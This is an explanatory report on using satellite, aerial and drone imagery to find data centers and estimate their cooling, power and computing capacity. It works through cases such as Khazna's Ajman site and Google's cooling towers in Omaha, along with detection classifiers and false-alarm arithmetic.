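# Observing data-center cooling, water use and waste heat from satellites and aircraft

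## How heat leaves a data center and which instruments can see it

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and they overheat and shut down unless the operator moves that heat outdoors as fast as they produce it. Big sites therefore need a lot of cooling equipment, and most of it has to stand in the open air, on roofs or beside walls, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it. Analysts use these images to find large computing facilities, estimate how much power and water they could use, and judge whether they are running.

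Neighbors and investors are among those who watch data centers from above. In Memphis, Tennessee, local authorities offered the AI company xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. By April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and after public complaints xAI began to dismantle the extra ones. Investors want to know when a facility starts work, if possible before its owner announces it. The space-industry newsletter Payload presented a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, as a sample of what hedge funds and traders could buy for that purpose.

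Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the growth of AI, compile a public database of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Governments can use the same images to plan electricity grids or assess a rival, and perhaps one day to check a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one layer of verification for future AI agreements, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing image-analysis team for nuclear safeguards as a precedent.

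### From the chip to the outside air

One megawatt (MW) of computing produces a million joules of heat every second. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, guidance from the main professional society for cooling engineers, lists 50 to 120 kilowatts or more per rack (a cabinet of servers) in a purpose-built AI data center. At those densities, 8 to 20 racks produce a megawatt of heat, and air alone cannot remove it.

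To carry heat away from a chip, a pump pushes liquid coolant through a cold plate, a metal block that sits on the chip. The warmed coolant flows to a nearby coolant distribution unit, where its heat passes through thin metal plates into a second loop that runs to the building's chiller. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes both loops as closed, meaning they exchange heat but not fluid.

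How much water the second loop needs follows from a short formula:

heat flow = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water has a specific heat of about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If it warms by 10 °C as it passes through the building, a flow of 24 litres a second carries away one megawatt of heat.

At the computing center described in NREL's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Cooling System Energy Efficiency*, operators require liquid to capture at least 90% of the heat. The rest, up to 100 kilowatts per megawatt, warms the room's air, which rises through a space above the ceiling and passes a wall of fans that cools it. In a hall without liquid cooling, all the heat enters the air. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, fans inside the servers blow hot air into the hall, indoor cooling units transfer the heat to chilled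 water, and chillers and cooling towers release it outside.

How the heat leaves the building depends on the weather. When the outdoor air is cooler than the returning water needs to be, the operator can run the water through coils and blow air over them. On hotter days, the heat has to move from cooler water to warmer air, which requires a chiller. A refrigerant in the chiller absorbs heat as it evaporates, and a compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air. The compressor's electricity also ends up as heat, so a chiller that draws 0.2 MW to remove 1 MW must shed 1.2 MW outdoors.

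Some operators cool their data centers without refrigeration. Berkeley Lab cools the Perlmutter supercomputer in California with only outside air and cooling towers, and planned the same for its successor, Doudna (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The mild climate helps, as do liquid-cooled chips, which can be cooled with warmer water than air-cooled servers require.

The last step makes data centers conspicuous. Air holds much less heat than water, so carrying off one megawatt with a 10 °C rise in air temperature takes about 100 kilograms of air, or 80 cubic metres, every second. A 100 MW facility needs about 8,000 cubic metres a second. Hotter coils reduce the flow because each cubic metre can then warm by more than 10 °C, but a facility that size still needs hundreds of fans with open sky above them.

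### Four ways out

**Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers** release heat straight into the air. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit that blows outside air over hot coils. From above, it looks like a box with a grid of small fans. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI share, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit in a long row. A dry cooler has the coils and fans but no compressor, and can be very hard to tell from a chiller from overhead. Both save water, but EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, notes that air-cooled chillers use more energy than water-cooled ones.

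**Cooling towers** remove heat by evaporating some of the warm water that trickles down through them while fans pull air past it. From above, a tower looks like a block with a few large fans. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The operator has to add water, called makeup water, to replace what evaporates and what it drains off to keep salts from building up. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a large evaporatively cooled site often needs more than 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) of water a day at its summer peak, and some planned sites could need up to 8 million gallons.

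Cooling towers often serve water-cooled chillers, which usually stand indoors, so the towers may be the only part of the cooling system visible from above. Some sites use more than one system; Colossus, for example, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Even specialists can confuse the types. Epoch AI at first analyzed the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers.

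**Once-through cooling** takes water from a river, lake or sea, warms it and returns it. Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025) calls one version deep lake water cooling, which draws cold water from far below the surface. A facility that uses once-through cooling may have few or no outdoor fans. An optical image might show a pump house at the shore, an intake screen or an outfall channel, unless the builders buried the pipes. A thermal image can show the returned water as a thermal plume, a patch of warmer water spreading from the discharge. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* includes a similar case, hot effluent entering the sea at the Ruwais refinery in the United Arab Emirates.

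**Heat reuse** sends a data center's warm water to a customer, such as a district heating network or a greenhouse. *Types of liquid cooling*, a guide from the pump maker Grundfos, describes a heat reuse system as an alternative to releasing the water's heat into the atmosphere. Little of this is visible from above except a heat-pump building or, during construction, a pipe route. Towns need much less heat in summer than in winter, but the servers run all year, so an operator that sells heat will normally keep ordinary coolers as well.

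The standard Amazon Web Services data center fits none of these descriptions. According to Epoch AI, it has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space.

### Power and capacity

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment alone uses, in megawatts. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, relates them:

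PUE = total facility power / IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached the computers. Companies publish PUE as an annual average; Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE, which is total power capacity divided by IT power capacity, is more useful for estimating how large a grid connection a site needs, because it allows for the hottest days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. A site with 100 MW of IT power would then need a total of 120 or 140 MW, so a wrong guess about the type of owner would change the estimate by about a sixth.

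Cooling capacity is the most heat that the installed cooling equipment can remove. It normally falls between IT power and total facility power, since the equipment must also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates it from the number and size of fans and converts the result to IT power. At a given moment the equipment may be removing less heat than its capacity, because operators install spare units, size the system for the worst day of summer, and sometimes finish the cooling months before the chips arrive. A roof full of chillers looks much the same in all these cases, so seeing the equipment is not enough to tell how much heat it is removing.

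Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. With their servers and networks, 10,000 H100s need roughly 14 MW of IT power. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site using the same 14 MW may have considerably more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips it uses.

### Optical, thermal and radar images

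Ground sample distance, or resolution for short, is the width on the ground of one image pixel. At 30 centimetres, a 5.5-metre cooling-tower fan spans 18 pixels. A chiller fan about a metre across spans only three, so the Federation of American Scientists expects chiller fans to be distinct only in images finer than 30 centimetres. At 10 metres, neither kind of fan is visible, but a 300-metre data hall still spans 30 pixels, which is enough to date when the land was cleared and when the roof was completed.

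Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10-metre resolution. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor supply sharper images.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit because they are warm, so they can work at night. They use two bands in which the atmosphere absorbs little, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and long-wave (about 8 to 14 micrometres), according to eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*. Clouds block most thermal infrared radiation. Analysts usually express the measured radiation as a brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would emit the same amount. Real surfaces emit less than a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and the ratio between the two, from 0 to 1, is the surface's emissivity. Bare metal has a low emissivity,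 so a metal roof can appear colder than it is. In night images from a test flight over Birkenhead, England, reproduced in eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, the dark shapes are probably metal-roofed buildings.

Thermal images are also coarser than optical ones because light spreads as it passes through a telescope, and the blur grows with the wavelength. In the same instrument, radiation of 4.5 micrometres blurs about nine times as much as green light, and a better detector cannot remove this blur. The US Landsat satellites measure long-wave radiation with pixels 100 metres wide, so a single pixel can include chillers, roof and parking lot. Each Landsat pixel covers the area of more than 800 HotSat-2 pixels.

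HotSat-2 belongs to the British company SatVu and measures mid-wave radiation. Its predecessor, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023 after six months in orbit. SatVu (2026) announced HotSat-2's launch on March 30, 2026, and SatNews (2026) reported that commercial service began on June 29, with still images and video clips of up to 60 seconds. The reseller UP42's *SatVu* page lists scenes of 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres and illustrates them with the Abilene data center. By day the satellite uses a narrower band that leaves out the shorter wavelengths, where reflected sunlight interferes most. UP42 also lists a daily revisit, but with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees, which enlarges the pixels. HotSat-1's pixels ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 metres depending on the angle, so daily images from HotSat-2 may not always have 3.5-metre pixels.

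A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out microwave pulses, records the echoes from many points along its orbit, and combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. This works at night and through cloud. Metal structures with sharp corners return strong echoes, so radar is good at showing new steelwork and equipment. It does not measure temperature, and a row of chillers can be harder to recognize in a radar image than in an ordinary photograph. The number of radar satellites is growing, and the Finnish company ICEYE put three more into orbit in December 2026 (SatNews, *ICEYE Launches Three SAR Satellites Including MDA CHORUS X-Band Spacecraft*, 2026).

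Aircraft and drones can carry optical or thermal cameras much closer than satellites can. Epoch AI uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a site has started to operate and exactly which cooling equipment it has. This only works where flying is allowed, which is usually less of a problem in Tennessee than over a site that a government wants to hide.

The revisit times and prices below are typical and vary with the supplier and the urgency of the order. UP42 prices HotSat-2 images in credits, its own unit.

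| Instrument | What it measures | Ground sample distance | Revisit time | Cost | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Reflected sunlight | 10 m | About 5 days | Free | Cloud, smoke, darkness |
| Commercial optical satellites | Reflected sunlight | About 30 cm | About a day, on order | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre; often hundreds to thousands per image | Cloud, smoke, darkness |
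| Landsat 8 and 9, thermal | Long-wave thermal infrared | 100 m | 8 days with both satellites | Free | Cloud |
| HotSat-2 | Mid-wave thermal infrared | 3.5 m at best | Daily | From 113,700 credits for a new scene, 56,900 for an archived one | Cloud |
| Commercial SAR satellites | Microwave echoes | About 25 cm to a few metres | About a day, on order | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per image | Tall structures, which hide the ground behind them; not cloud or darkness |
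| Aircraft | Reflected sunlight or thermal infrared | A few centimetres to about 1 m | On demand | Thousands of dollars per flight | Low cloud, closed airspace |
| Drones | Reflected sunlight or thermal infrared | About 1 to 10 cm | On demand | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per visit | Wind, rain, short range, closed airspace |

SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first pictures from HotSat-2's sister satellite in December, and SatVu intends to have ten or more satellites in orbit within two to three years. Most other recent thermal satellites serve purposes that need less detail. The German company constellr's first satellite (ESA, *HiVE's Sky-Bee-1*) and Hydrosat's VanZyl-2 (Oxford, 2025) mainly monitor crops and drought, with pixels tens of metres wide. The three FireSat satellites (Fire & Safety Journal Americas, *FireSat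 satellites launch to boost global wildfire detection from space*, 2026) detect flames, which are hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller. The European Sentinel-3C maps land and sea temperature in pixels about a kilometre wide.

A closer competitor to the HotSats may come from Hydrosat. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that the company is developing high-resolution thermal imaging for government intelligence and surveillance. Until such a system flies, outside analysts who want to distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it in thermal infrared satellite images depend largely on one company with two satellites.

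### Equipment, temperature and change

A thermal image measures surface temperatures, but a data center puts most of its heat into moving air or water vapor, which barely register. A warm coil is good evidence that something is running, but it does not give a figure in megawatts. SatVu, which sells thermal imagery, therefore overreaches in *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2*, a release reposted by the trade body ADS, when it calls thermal intelligence the only kind of data that can settle questions of operating status and capacity use.

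Optical and radar images have a different limitation, because they show equipment whether or not it is switched on. A series of images can also provide strong evidence of change over time. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this statement with images of the site. The foundations were still unfinished eighteen days before the announcement, and the steel neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the foundations in the earlier image were unfinished under any reading of the phrase.

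No image measures electrical power or computation directly. To convert a fan count to megawatts, an analyst has to assume how much heat each unit can remove, what the PUE is and how hard the equipment is working. Converting megawatts to computation requires a further assumption about the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to extract. The Federation of American Scientists answers that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. These positions differ little, since an analyst can broadly estimate capacity while knowing very little about the chips. Two halls with identical chillers and equally warm coils can hold different processors, and one may be training an AI model while the other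 mines cryptocurrency.

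## Finding candidate sites and telling data centers from other buildings

Sharp satellite images of a whole country are too expensive to buy. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the usual price range, one set covering the contiguous United States (about 8 million square kilometres) would cost $120 million, and new construction would make it out of date within months. Analysts therefore start with text, such as a news story or a permit, to narrow the search to a county. They then use free, coarse images to narrow it to a few building sites before they buy any images sharp enough to show generators or fans.

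### From a news story to a rooftop

Epoch AI gets its first leads from company announcements, newspapers, social media and other people's databases. A lead may narrow the location only to a county. For example, the New York Times alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and they read that some of these were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of a large part of the county and found a big patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. They concluded that these were data centers because they looked like an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana.

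The comparison mattered more than usual here because Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans. Large companies reuse their designs, so each confirmed building makes the next one easier to recognize. The method doesn't work for a single building of an unfamiliar design, such as one commissioned by a government, because the analyst has nothing to compare it with.

A search for one company's data center sometimes turns up another's. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. When images alone don't reveal a location, its researchers use AI tools to search for documents that give an address. In the United States, the most useful are often air quality permits, which data centers normally need because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. *American Data Centers* describes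 a map of 1,240 US sites that Business Insider built from such permits. However, local governments differ in what they put online, and many countries publish much less.

The next step is to look for cleared land, which anyone can do for free. The Center for Progressive Reform (CPR, 2026) offers a script that downloads Sentinel-2 images of a six-kilometre square (600 by 600 pixels). The script searches a 30-day window for an image with little cloud, then fetches another from a year earlier. Comparing images from the same season helps users avoid mistaking a harvested field for a building site.

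A computer can also date the clearing from the loss of plants. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, and Sentinel-2 measures both, which gives a standard vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

On the vegetation index, dense vegetation scores close to 1 and bare soil or concrete close to 0. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* found a detectable construction break between 2020 and 2025 at 19 sites. Fourteen sites lost at least 0.15 on the index, with a median loss of 0.35, and the loss stayed within the construction footprint. The index is less useful in a desert, where there is little vegetation to clear. It also cannot distinguish a future data center from a future warehouse or housing estate.

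The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings can be too generic. The Madison County search does not refute that view, since the researchers already knew the county and the company. They had at most a few thousand square kilometres to search and good reason to expect at least one data center there.

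### Telling a data hall from a warehouse

A data hall is a very large building, usually with a flat or gently sloping roof in white or another pale color, but so are many warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking along the building's edges, since one with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Most of this equipment is recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters, although identifying small chiller fans requires a sharper image.

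A data center's cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, and in some images its fans appear only as dark holes. Many other buildings also have cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower is therefore weak evidence that a very large building is a data center. It is much stronger evidence for a small building, because 10 MW of computing fits into roughly 2,000 square metres and few other buildings of that size need an array of towers.

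Backup generators look like long, thin, pale boxes, often similar to shipping containers. They stand in regular rows along the sides of the hall, have no visible fans on top, and may have exhaust stacks sticking up. In the United States, a substation, which changes the voltage of the incoming power, usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames, cables and box-shaped transformers. A similar yard without transformers is probably a switchyard, which only routes power. In China and the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside a plain rectangular building, so an analyst has to look for the cables coming out of it. A substation next to a data hall may also serve other customers.

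None of these features alone identifies a data center. Hospitals have chillers and backup generators, and a metal smelter needs a substation. Finding all three on a scale that seems excessive for the building rules out most alternatives, although a chip factory can also have them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellites may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and suggest that cooling may be a key difference.

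Cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell from data centers because they are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 domestic mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Miners can usually tolerate stopping during a power cut, so a site with plenty of cooling and no generators may well be a mine. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power demand, so a short row of generators does not rule out an AI data center.

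Scher and Thiergart also think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Analysts who label a site an AI data center usually base this on who owns it, when it opened and what the owner has said publicly.

### The construction sequence and the Ajman case

Construction is often easier to follow than operation. Builders change large areas of ground over many months, whereas a finished data center may show little change from one year to the next except the cars in its parking lot. The Federation of American Scientists divides the work into eight steps:

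1. Site clearing
2. Data hall planning
3. Foundation work
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding, when builders add the outer panels
7. Installation of cooling, ventilation and substations
8. Commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring them into use

Detecting steel frames and cooling units requires sharper images than the free ones from Sentinel-2. Cladding goes mostly on vertical walls, which are hard to see in satellite images taken from directly overhead, and commissioning may not be visible in optical images.

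The weeks between foundation and roof are especially valuable because the floor is visible from above. An analyst may be able to see the hall's layout and estimate how many rows of racks it will hold. Once the roof is on, an analyst has to rely on archived images to see the layout, but these are easier to get from providers than new ones.

The sequence also gives a rough check on announced opening dates. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a site with bare foundations is unlikely to open in three months. Predicting the opening date is riskier because work can stall, as it did when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

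The Federation of American Scientists collected dated images of Khazna's data center in Ajman that show much of this sequence. The company had announced a site of 100,000 square metres with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. A site that size covers about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so these free images can fill some of the gaps between sharper ones.

| Date of image | What the image shows | What Khazna announced |
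|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units | Nothing yet about this location |
| October 14, 2024 (10 m) | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | October 15: ground broken, operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line is a road in the early stages of paving | |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east | April 21: "steel structures" complete, initial phase due in December 2026 |
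| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Thin metal frames on much of the building, but none at its eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 (10 m) | A roof well under way | |

The late May image is stronger evidence than the April one against Khazna's announcement that the steelwork was complete, because it shows the site still at the foundation stage five weeks after the announcement. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the press release was optimistic or strategically timed. The claim that it was optimistic is well supported, but the images cannot show whether anyone chose the timing on purpose.

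Khazna also said it had broken ground, and the image from the day before confirms this. The original opening date would have required the company to finish in less than a year. The revised date for the initial phase, December 2026, is 26 months after the first announcement, which is within the normal range. An analyst using only the images would have rejected the original date and found the revised one plausible.

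### Teaching a computer to search

Searching by hand is slow and tiring. CDC's *Strategies for Identifying Cooling Towers*, a US public health guide to finding towers during disease outbreaks, recommends working through a grid, marking each find as "possible" or "probable", and allowing for eye strain. It also warns that online maps may be out of date in rural or fast-growing areas, where developers build many large data centers.

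People have been trying to automate the search for data centers for at least a decade. *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), a master's thesis at South Dakota State University, used 79 scenes from the Landsat 8 satellite. The satellite's sharpest pixels are 15 metres wide, too coarse to show a fan, so a classifier has to rely on the broad pattern of the building and its surroundings.

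Buskirk developed two ways of turning the area around a pixel into numbers. One measures how sharply brightness changes along circles around the pixel, and counts how often changes of each size occur at each distance. The other reads the brightness around a circle as a wave and splits it into frequencies:

c(k) = (1/2π) ∫ f(θ) e^(−ikθ) dθ

Here f(θ) is the brightness at angle θ, and c(k) is the strength and phase of the pattern that repeats k times around the circle. Rotating the scene changes the phase of c(k) but not its absolute value. Buskirk kept only the absolute values, so a building had the same description whichever way it faced. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, then separated data centers from everything else. An evolutionary algorithm picked the settings that gave the best accuracy on the same small dataset, so the classifier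 could easily do worse on new places.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published code for a newer classifier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

With only four small sites in the test, a classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If there were ten and the classifier missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred sites, the limit would be 3%. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, and they caution that their 10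 MW detection threshold rests on this single analysis.

TowerScout, a program for finding cooling towers rather than data centers, has had a much more thorough test. Cooling towers can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, so investigators need to find every tower near an outbreak quickly. In *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations*, Wong, Segura and colleagues (2024) trained the program on 2,051 images containing 7,292 towers. They made 119 of these images by pasting towers into pictures of Atlanta, Chicago and Houston to add variety.

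TowerScout uses two models to find cooling towers. The first marks possible towers and assigns each a probability. The program drops objects below 0.25, accepts those at 0.65 or above, and uses the second model to check a cropped image of each of the rest. Wong and colleagues tested TowerScout on images that were not used in training, including some from two cities absent from the training data.

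| Test area | Towers in images | Found | Missed | False detections | Share of towers found | Share of detections correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Philadelphia | 1,663 | 1,582 | 81 | 174 | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| Boston (not in training) | 631 | 578 | 53 | 137 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Athens, Georgia (not in training) | 61 | 53 | 8 | 9 | 86.9% | 85.5% |

The program did somewhat worse in the unfamiliar cities, though the Athens figures are rough because they are based on only 61 towers. It mistook other air-conditioning units, water towers and patio umbrellas for cooling towers, but some of its apparent false detections were real towers that the human labelers had overlooked. It cannot find towers that are under a cover or have fans on the side.

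Specialists also make many errors. Wong and colleagues asked four epidemiologists to search the same 45 blocks of New York City for cooling towers. They took 84 minutes on average and found between 269 and 375 towers, while the program took 7.6 seconds and found 351. Because the experts' counts varied so widely, there is no fully reliable count to check the program against.

An analyst could use TowerScout as one part of a data center search, but it would miss the many data centers without cooling towers and flag many other buildings that have them. CDC's *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease* says the program can be retrained to detect any object visible in satellite images, which could include rows of chillers or generators. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated data center detection "primarily conceptual at present." That slightly understates the progress, since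 Clymer's classifier exists, but its trial used a modest set of images, far fewer than a search of a continent would require.

### Why a good classifier still raises thousands of false alarms

The difficulty with a continent is that nearly all of its large buildings are something else. Suppose a classifier examines a million large buildings, finds every data center, and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are real is

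real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms)

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. If all of them were among the million buildings, between 3% and 12% of the alarms would be data centers. The estimate was probably too low, and companies have built many more since, but even 3,000 data centers would make up less than a quarter of the alarms.

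TowerScout's scores look so much better partly because Wong and colleagues collected its New York and Philadelphia test images from addresses known to have cooling towers. A random stretch of farmland would contain few towers and many round objects, so a much smaller share of the program's detections would be correct.

A classifier that raises ten thousand false alarms is still useful, because it has removed about 99% of the buildings. At ten minutes each, checking the false alarms would take one analyst about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work. Buying a new high-resolution image for each one at $300 would add $3 million, which a government could easily afford but a residents' group could not.

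A second automatic test would reduce the number of false alarms. If a test for generators also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, only 100 false alarms would remain. In practice more would remain, because the two tests tend to be wrong about the same buildings. A hospital wrongly flagged by the first test because of its chillers is likely to have backup generators as well.

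The other remedy is to search where data centers are more likely to be. Suppose an analyst searches a county because of a news report that a cloud company is building there, and one in 20 of the county's large new buildings is a data center. With the same classifier and the same 1% false-alarm rate, about 84% of the flagged buildings would then be data centers, a bigger improvement than a considerably better classifier would bring.

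### Unlisted and hidden sites

A list built from news and permits leans toward sites that people have written about. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that began with 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States. In November 2025 these held an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites by August 4, 2026, and by December the estimated share had reached 46%. The interval around that estimate is wide, so the database may be missing anywhere from 21% to 70% of the world's capacity.

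Epoch AI leaves out many sites on purpose, so the missing part does not consist only of hidden data centers. With some exceptions, it includes only data centers that start operating in 2024 or later, so it mostly does not count AI chips in older buildings. It gives priority to large sites but accepts smaller ones outside the United States to balance its coverage. It acknowledges that many data centers are under 100 MW and could together provide a significant amount of computing, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story or existing database. Some of these obscure sites may be rooms in ordinary office or industrial buildings.

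Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, when its list of sites accounted for only 15% of the total. For at least 60% of the chips, then, the owner was known but the building was not on the list. Chips that Google or Microsoft bought openly and installed in unlisted buildings are not hidden in a way that would concern a treaty inspector.

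Many sites missing from one list appear on another. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, ten times as many sites as Epoch AI covered worldwide in August 2026. Google publishes a directory of its own data centers, and commercial directories such as Baxtel and Data Center Map cover many companies. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar building with chillers, generators and a substation should check these sources and local permits before suspecting concealment. A building missing from all of them deserves a closer look, though its owner may just be a company that nobody has written about.

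## Estimating power from visible cooling equipment

After identifying a building as a data center, an analyst needs to work out how many megawatts it can use. Owners often withhold this figure or publish only what they hope to build. Epoch AI estimates it by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images. Denain, a researcher there, told 404 Media that the team wants the power figure first because they can derive computing capacity and construction cost from it, and that cooling is a useful clue when there is little other information.

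The result is a capacity, not the power in use on a given day.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of unit, because a fan on a cooling tower removes far more heat than a fan on an air-cooled chiller. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one and, for cooling towers, measures the diameter of the fans. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one unit from a regression it fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The regression for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate regression. The floor area of a unit can also be an input.

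Such a formula can work because a cooling unit can only remove as much heat as its moving air can carry, and more or larger fans move more air. But the fans must be measured fairly accurately. A fan's area grows with the square of its diameter, so if capacity grows with area, a one-pixel error in the diameter of a 5.5-metre fan changes the capacity estimate by 11% with 30-centimetre pixels and 19% with 50-centimetre pixels.

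Two formulas turn the capacity of one unit into the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, which allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, is greater than 1 but smaller than the peak PUE. If a hall has 50 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, its total cooling capacity is 100 MW. Dividing this by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 91 MW, and multiplying the IT power by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 127 MW for the whole facility.

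Epoch AI chose its default peak PUEs, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, by judgment, starting from published averages. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical data center that rents out space. Epoch AI expects peak values to be slightly higher than averages, and to be lower for the largest cloud companies than for other operators.

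By that reasoning, 1.4 looks a little low, because it lies between two averages and a peak should be higher than both. But new buildings may well be more efficient than those in a survey, which would lower the ratio. In November 2025, Epoch AI put the typical ratio of facility power to IT power at about 1.3. The choice between 1.3 and 1.4 changes the facility estimate by only 8%, and an error in the cooling capacity can change it much more.

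### Google's towers in Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha is one of the few where Epoch AI's model can be checked, because an air permit lists the water flow through its cooling towers. For the seven towers beside one building, which have fourteen 5.5-metre fans in total, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

The permit puts the nominal capacity at 144,480 US gallons of water a minute. By the cooling industry's convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit's figure therefore converts as follows:

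144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is good evidence that the model can estimate a tower's rated size from its fans. It is weaker evidence for the model's heat estimates, because the permit lists only the water flow rate. Converting that flow to heat assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would carry about 305 MW of heat.

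An analyst can estimate IT power by dividing cooling capacity by the cooling overhead. With Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, the overhead must lie between 1 and 1.2, so IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW. An overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 191 MW and, at that PUE, a total facility power of about 230 MW.

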